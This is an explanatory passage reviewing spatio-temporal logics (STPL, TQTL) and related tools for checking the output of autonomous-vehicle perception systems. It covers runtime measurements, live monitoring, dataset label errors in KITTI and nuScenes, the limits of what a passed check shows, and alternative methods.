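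Deshmukh and colleagues attribute formula 14's time to its many region operations. This is partly right, because formula 10 also has two variables and a stored frame but no regions, and it takes less than a fifth of the time. But formula 15 uses regions too, so region operations seem to be slow mainly when the program has to recompute them for every pair of frames and every pair of objects. Replacing overlap with center distance in the occlusion rule cuts the time by only 28% at 200 frames, which is a small gain for a less realistic rule.

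An engineer who finds a check too slow should first look for a version with fewer object variables and no stored frame. It is unclear from the timings which of these two changes matters more, since every formula that stores a frame also has at least two object variables. The simpler version must also mean the same thing as the original. For example, formula 14 fails when an object disappears, but formula 15 fails in that case only if the tool treats a missing object as an empty region.

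Splitting a recording into shorter pieces can also reduce checking time. The time to check the occlusion rule almost triples between 100 and 200 frames, even though the rule involves only each frame and the next. Checking 50 frames takes 4.97 seconds, so checking 200 frames in four pieces would take about 20 seconds instead of 47. Neighboring pieces would have to share a frame so that every pair of consecutive frames is still checked. Splitting doesn't work for the class-stability rule, which compares frames any distance apart.

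To measure the effect of crowded scenes, the authors altered the data to contain a set number of objects and ran formula 16 on 25 frames:

| Objects per frame | Seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | |
| 10 | 0.441 | 7.4 times |
| 20 | 2.419 | 5.5 times |
| 40 | 20.027 | 8.3 times |

With three object variables, the bound predicts an eightfold increase per doubling, and the measured increase is close to that. The authors suggest evaluating the assignments in parallel to reduce the running time.

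Deshmukh and colleagues also conclude that useful requirements outside their efficient fragments are practical to monitor. Their timings do not establish this for nested freeze operators, because none of the formulas they timed has more than one freeze operator. They report only a verdict on the six-frame clip for the rule about objects that leave on the right.

### Monitoring during a drive

Monitoring a vehicle on the road requires checking the data before the recording ends. Balakrishnan and colleagues, from Deshmukh's group at USC with partners at Toyota and Arizona State University, built PerceMon to do this online. It receives one frame at a time and keeps only as many past frames (the history) and future frames (the horizon) as the formula needs. When the buffer is full, each new frame replaces the oldest. PerceMon has to wait for the future frames to arrive, so its verdict on a rule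 about the next second comes a second late.

This works only for formulas that cover a limited number of frames. The class-stability rule doesn't qualify because it covers every later frame. An engineer could instead check at each frame whether every object has the same class as in the previous frame. This check needs a buffer of two frames and catches the same changes as long as the object stays in view.

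*PerceMon* predates the name STPL and calls the language Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL). It refers to Hekmatnejad's 2021 dissertation for the details. Its printed grammar has object quantifiers, stored frames and regions, but neither "spatial always" nor "spatial eventually", so it could not express the fast formula 15.

The authors connected PerceMon to CARLA, a driving simulator, through ROS, a system that passes messages between robot programs. YOLO detected objects in the simulated camera images and SORT tracked them. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian steps into the road. The authors added between one and ten other vehicles and timed two rules, one that confident detections must already have existed a frame earlier and one that boxes must move smoothly:

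| Average number of objects | Consistent detection (seconds per frame) | Smooth movement (seconds per frame) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000070 | 0.0000073 |
| 5 | 0.000014 | 0.000023 |
| 10 | 0.00054 | 0.00063 |

At 25 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.04 seconds, and even the longest time is less than 2% of that interval. But between five and ten objects the times rise 39-fold and 27-fold, when a fourfold increase would be expected with two object variables. The paper does not explain the jump or specify the hardware. Both rules also refer back only one frame. The measurements are therefore good evidence that simple rules can run live in light traffic, but weak evidence about crowded streets or rules that span several seconds.

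Deshmukh's group has since tried another method on a related problem. In *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata*, Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues (2025) translate a formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each new snapshot arrives. The same automaton can check both recorded and live data, and its size grows only in proportion to the number of locations and the length of the formula (longer time limits make the formula longer).

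Their formulas describe networks, for example whether a drone can reach a ground station through other drones. The set of locations is fixed in advance, and the logic has no bounding boxes and no quantifiers over a changing list of objects, so the translation does not work for perception data without changes. It also has its own combinatorial explosion, because the monitor may have to list every route through the network.

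### A fast filter for large archives

One purpose of STPL is to search thousands of hours of recordings. If 1,000 hours of video at 25 frames a second were cut into 200-frame pieces, checking them all against the occlusion rule would take about eight months on the machine Deshmukh and colleagues used. They acknowledge that very large datasets may be impractical to search without further optimization, and propose searching them first with a faster method.

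Their candidate is the spatial regular expression (SpRE), which Fainekos and Hoxha developed with colleagues at Toyota; Deshmukh was not involved. Ordinary regular expressions describe patterns in text, such as one or more digits followed by a letter. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) replaces the characters with conditions on a frame. One of its queries looks for one or more frames in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a car's, then one or more with a pedestrian but no such overlap, then one or more with an overlap again.

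Their tool, STREM, turns the query into an automaton and tracks every state the automaton could be in after the frames read so far. For queries without region operations, its worst-case time for one pass grows linearly with the number of frames and the number of objects. In benchmarks on up to 150,000 frames, it found more than 20,000 matches in 0.296 seconds.

STREM is this fast partly because it does not follow objects from frame to frame. The pedestrian query found 336 matches in the Woven Planet Perception dataset, but the pedestrian at the start of a match may not be the one at the end. Anderson and colleagues recommend checking the results with STPL.

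A filter must also match every violation of the requirement, even if it matches some acceptable data too, or it will discard violations. For example, when an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian, a frame with a cyclist is always followed by a frame with a pedestrian, so a filter can safely search for that pattern. This would leave STPL little to check on an empty road, but it would save no work on a street where cyclists and pedestrians are always in view. Neither paper measures how long the two tools take together.

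*Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction on identity. It extends the language with object quantifiers that span a whole pattern, so a query can require the same car to appear in two consecutive frames, or every pedestrian to stay at least a meter from a truck. This brings SpRE much closer to STPL. But the quantifiers required new matching algorithms, and the paper gives no running times for them, so the extended version may not be as fast as the 2024 one.

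The researchers used the extended language to produce training data for a language model. They wrote 15 query templates and ran them on labeled scenes of up to 16 frames, which produced more than 27,000 examples. Each example has a question in English, a list of objects in text form, the matching frames and an explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on these examples to find the matching frames itself. Training raised its F1 score from 48.5% to 87.5%. F1 combines the share of returned frames that are correct with the share of correct frames that are returned. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 84.8% when they tested it in May 2025, though newer models have since overtaken it.

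The trained model returned exactly the right set of frames for 64.5% of the queries, but for only 53.1% of those that follow the same object or cover all objects over time. The authors acknowledge that it generalizes less well than GPT-4.1. The model cannot replace a monitor, because the matching program that produced its training answers evaluates the same queries exactly.

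## What the checks have found and what a passed check shows

The main result of an STPL check so far concerns mistakes by human annotators. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their occlusion rule on KITTI's tracking benchmark, a set of 21 driving sequences in which annotators drew boxes around objects and noted how much of each object was hidden. They gave these labels to the monitor as if a perception system had produced them. The monitor found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 sequences.

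### Inconsistent labels in KITTI

The paper shows sequence 0008, which has 390 images, in detail. The monitor took less than two seconds to flag frames 11, 15 and 261. In each, a car is labeled "largely occluded", while the same car was labeled "partly occluded" one frame earlier.

That change is not suspicious in itself, since cars do drive behind things. The formula instead tests whether an object that vanishes while away from the image border has a box that overlaps another object's box. The three cars still had labels, so they had not vanished. The authors don't explain the connection, but they presumably treated a largely occluded car as a vanished one. A flag would then mean that an annotator labeled a car as largely occluded although no other box overlapped its box.

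On this reading, some flags could be false alarms. A car hidden by a wall or a tree could be correctly labeled "largely occluded" and still be flagged if the wall or tree doesn't have its own box. The formula can also miss wrong labels, because overlap in an image does not show which object is in front. A car that hides the one behind it could be wrongly labeled "largely occluded" and still pass.

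Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the flagged labels wrong, but they report no false-alarm rate and no independent check by a second annotator. They also don't say how many labels they flagged in the other 16 sequences. A single flag makes a sequence fail, so the count of 17 failures in 21 sequences is a poor measure of how common the problem is. In sequence 0008, it affects fewer than 1% of the images. The result is good evidence that the monitor can quickly find places in a well-known dataset that are worth rechecking.

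The paper also has two examples from nuScenes, a driving dataset with camera images and labeled lidar points. In the first, an oncoming car is visible in the camera image, but no lidar point falls on it and the annotations omit it. One frame later, the lidar hits the car and the annotations include it. The car's sudden appearance in the annotations violates a requirement that any car driving toward the test vehicle must have existed in the previous frame. The requirement also fails when a car first comes into range, so someone has to look at the camera image to tell the two cases apart.

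In the second example, the annotations still include a car for two frames while another car hides it, although its box contains no lidar points. The authors note that a tracker may be right to do this, but they introduce their formula as a way to detect such cases as wrong classifications. The requirement they then write exempts hidden cars, and the recording satisfies it, so this check found no fault. The authors released the formulas and results for their other examples with the tool, but not for these two. Both are better read as illustrations of what the logic can express than as findings about nuScenes.

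### Tests of detectors

Earlier checks with TQTL found faults in detectors. In the 2019 test of SqueezeDet and YOLO by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the most common faults were missed or misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common, according to a USC Viterbi article that gives no counts. In one case, a detector classified a cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian because the bicycle's tire looked like a thin vertical line.

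The logic alone cannot sort faults into these categories. If a box is present in one frame and absent in the next, either the detector missed a real object or the earlier box marked an object that was not there. The formula fails in both cases, so a person has to look at the video to tell which happened.

In a later study, *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023) used the same approach to compare ordinary YOLO with IA-YOLO, which adjusts each image before detection. They explain that fog and darkness change an image in ways that a detector's training data may not cover. In IA-YOLO, a small neural network takes a reduced version of the image and sets six filters, including ones for fog, contrast and sharpness. YOLO then detects objects in the filtered image.

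The researchers, who included Deshmukh, took ten short clips from dashcam videos on YouTube, each with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. None had ground-truth labels. Their rule was that if a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence must stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. PerceMon gave each clip a score, which is positive if the clip satisfies the rule:

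| Conditions | YOLO | IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Fog (4 clips) | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.29, 0.51 |
| Night (6 clips) | 0.28, 0.10, −0.25, 0.07, 0.29, −0.25 | 0.54, 0.22, 0.22, 0.30, 0.58, 0.18 |

YOLO passed four of the ten clips and IA-YOLO passed all ten. YOLO's six failures all scored −0.25, which is the lowest possible margin (0 − 0.25) if the tool gives a missing pedestrian a confidence of zero. YOLO therefore probably lost the pedestrian completely in at least one frame of each failed clip, but the score doesn't show whether this happened in one frame or all four.

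The rule also applies only after a detector has reported a pedestrian, so a detector that never reports one passes. This doesn't explain IA-YOLO's better results, because five of its scores are above 0.3, and by the logic's definitions, a finite score that high requires reported pedestrians whose confidence stays above 0.55. But the rule cannot show whether the reported pedestrians were real, or whether IA-YOLO missed others.

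Mallick and colleagues selected the clips themselves and set the thresholds partly to help the comparison. They also mention cases where IA-YOLO's confidence drops too low in one of the consecutive frames, but these cases do not appear among the ten scores. The study shows that the method can compare two detectors without labels, but ten clips are too few to show how much better IA-YOLO is.

What both studies found about detectors is now mainly of historical interest, because SqueezeDet dates from 2017, the YOLO version in the 2023 study from 2018 and IA-YOLO from 2022. Of the two extensions planned in 2019, live monitoring followed in 2021 with PerceMon, but retraining a detector on the errors found using the logic was still only a plan in the 2023 study.

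### Passing while wrong

Suppose that one pedestrian stands in full view for 100 frames. Four detectors report the following, and an engineer checks them against the class-stability rule and the rule that vanished objects must be hidden:

| Detector output | Class stability | Vanished objects |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in 99 frames, a cyclist in one | Fails | Passes |
| A car in every frame | Passes | Passes |
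| Nothing in any frame | Passes | Passes |
| The pedestrian and a phantom car in every frame | Passes | Passes |

The only detector that fails gets 99 frames right and reports no objects that aren't there. If the identifiers are right, a violation of class stability shows that at least one label is wrong. Passing the check shows only that the labels agree with one another.

An engineer who used only such checks to choose between detectors, or to train one, would therefore reward a detector for never revising its first guess.

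Hekmatnejad and colleagues don't present these rules as complete tests. They call them "basic sanity checks", and they point out that a data stream can contain ground truth alongside the perception system's output. A requirement can then state how far, how often and under what conditions the output may deviate from the truth. Their own examples always use one or the other, but the existing grammar is enough to write such a rule. If the labels have a class of their own, an engineer can require that every labeled pedestrian overlap a detected one:

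$$\Box\,\forall id_1.\,\big(C(id_1)=\text{LabeledPedestrian} \rightarrow \exists id_2.\,(C(id_2)=\text{Pedestrian} \wedge \boxed{\exists}\,(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2)))\big)$$

The detector that always reports a car now fails, and so does the one that reports nothing. A second formula with the roles reversed would catch reports of pedestrians who aren't there. But both formulas need labels, which large archives usually lack. The labels must also be correct, and the KITTI result is a reason to check them first.

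### When the identifiers are wrong

Most of the authors' formulas follow an object by its identifier and assume that the tracker never confuses two objects. Dropping this assumption properly would require reasoning about probabilities, which they leave out of the logic. As a substitute, they suggest replacing the condition $id_1=id_2$ with

$$\boxed{\exists}\,(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2)) \wedge C(id_1)=C(id_2)$$

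Two detections now count as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This can help when identifiers change between frames, as they do in the six-frame KITTI clip. In frame 0, pedestrian 4 spans pixels 861 to 954. In frame 1, identifier 4 is gone, and pedestrian 3 has jumped to pixels 877 to 972. This is almost certainly the person who was pedestrian 4. Under a rule that uses identifiers, one pedestrian would vanish and another would jump across the image. The overlap condition matches the two boxes correctly.

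However, the same condition makes the class-stability rule useless. If two detections must have the same class to count as one object, the rule can never detect a change of class. An engineer could require only that the boxes overlap, but then neighboring objects get mixed up. In frame 0, SqueezeDet seems to have detected the rider twice, once with the bicycle as cyclist 2 and once alone as pedestrian 3. The cyclist's box in frame 1 overlaps both earlier boxes, so the rule would report that a pedestrian had turned into a cyclist.

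The substitute also fails when an object moves by more than its own width between frames, as a distant pedestrian may when the car turns, so the authors assume a high enough frame rate. The substitute takes longer to check because it needs stored frames and region operations. An engineer who doubts the tracker would do better to test it separately, with a rule about smooth movement, before relying on formulas that use its identifiers.

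### Verdicts without a degree

STPL returns true or false for the whole recording, so one changed label in an hour of driving gives the same verdict as a label that flickers throughout. To reach that verdict, the monitor computes a result for each starting frame, which gives an engineer more detail. In KITTI, it identified individual failing frames, and counting them gives a rough measure of how often a system fails.

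This count does not show how serious each failure is. Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave open whether a meaningful graded measure can be defined. They would like one for generating test cases and perhaps for training neural networks, since both require measuring whether a small change has brought the system closer to a violation.

Scoring how well a rule is met is harder with regions than it was in TQTL. If two boxes must not overlap, the area of their intersection could measure how badly they break the rule. But separate boxes have an intersection of zero whether they are one pixel apart or 500, so a passing score would need to use distance instead. A formula might then combine areas in square pixels, distances in pixels, and confidences between 0 and 1. TQTL scores "and" by taking the smallest number, but here the result would depend mostly on the choice of units. The designers would have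 to convert the numbers to a common scale, and the right scale depends on what the driving software does with the errors.

### Other ways to catch a perception fault

A second source of information makes it easier to catch a detector that makes the same mistake in every frame. PerSyS, a monitoring system by Antonante and colleagues (2021), compares the outputs of different parts of a perception system. It builds on a model for finding faulty processors in a computer whose processors test one another. If the lidar and radar modules agree but the camera module disagrees with both, and at most one of the three is faulty, then the camera module must be the faulty one. But if lidar and radar share a fault, the method identifies the wrong module as faulty.

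Hekmatnejad and colleagues think PerSyS has a different goal. They argue that it depends on a correct model of how the modules relate and that its constraints are less expressive than STPL formulas. The two approaches can also be combined. An engineer could put the camera's and the lidar's objects into one data stream and write an STPL formula that requires them to match, much like the formula with labeled pedestrians. That formula would catch a camera that always mistakes a pedestrian for a car, without hand-made labels.

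Neither method shows whether an error endangers anyone. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela and colleagues start from a safety requirement on the whole vehicle, such as stopping for pedestrians. They measure the detector's errors in a confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each class for each true class. A second version organizes the table by the conditions that matter to the requirement instead of by class. From these error rates and a model of the vehicle, they compute the probability that the vehicle meets the requirement. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may not lower that probability if the vehicle stops for both.

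This needs labeled data, and error rates alone don't show how errors are distributed over time, which STPL was designed to examine. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians 5% of the time and the vehicle has three frames in which to notice one. If the misses are independent, the vehicle overlooks one pedestrian in 8,000. If the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, it overlooks one in 20. The confusion matrix is identical in both cases. STPL's occlusion rule fails the first detector, because pedestrians disappear from its output without being occluded, but passes the second, which is far more dangerous. An engineer therefore needs both the error rate and the pattern of errors over time.

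Kapoor and colleagues question the use of an object list. Citing STPL's paper, they argue that to check a property such as "the gripper is holding the object", an engineer must usually add a classifier, which can be brittle or badly calibrated, and that each new concept may need another one. In their Embedding Temporal Logic (2026), a condition instead holds if the distance between the embeddings of the current camera image and a reference image is below a threshold.

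In one of their examples, the requirement is that a robot has not grasped an object, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four time steps, the distance to the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last value exceeds the threshold, and in that frame the robot has grasped the object. The researchers use held-out examples to choose thresholds, which gives a statistical guarantee as long as later data resemble those examples. They report that the monitor agrees closely with the true state in navigation and manipulation tasks.

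Their objection applies less to a car that already produces an object list, because STPL then adds no new classifier. Embedding Temporal Logic also depends on a learned network, and the paper acknowledges that nearby vectors don't always correspond to the same logical condition. It has no object quantifiers, so it cannot state that every pedestrian must keep the same class. A carmaker and a supplier would also find it easier to negotiate over how many frames a pedestrian may go missing than over reference images and a distance of 0.409.

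### Cars without an object list, and use in industry

The objection is stronger for vehicles whose driving software does not use a list of objects. Kapoor and colleagues describe systems that pass learned vectors directly to the planning software. An end-to-end driving network, which learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, may never produce a list. Developers can train such a network to output one as well, and STPL can check it, but the network's decisions need not depend on that list. It could list a pedestrian correctly and still drive as if the road were empty. A passed check would therefore show less than it would have for Uber's 2018 software, which used an object's class to predict its path.

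There is more evidence that companies are interested in these methods than that they use them. Toyota, which employs two of STPL's authors, helped fund the study by Mallick and colleagues, as did Siemens and an Airbus institute. Skysong Innovations, which licenses Arizona State University's inventions, advertises the TQTL method as a way to find poor perception in a dataset without ground truth. The advertisement shows that the university is offering the method, but not that any carmaker has adopted it or written its formulas into a supplier's contract.

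In their 2021 project poster, Fainekos and colleagues asked whether the automated vehicles then driving in Arizona satisfied safe-driving requirements. They also planned evaluations on the KITTI and nuScenes datasets and on a platform of small model race cars. The STPL paper uses both datasets but reports no tests on the model cars or on vehicles in service.
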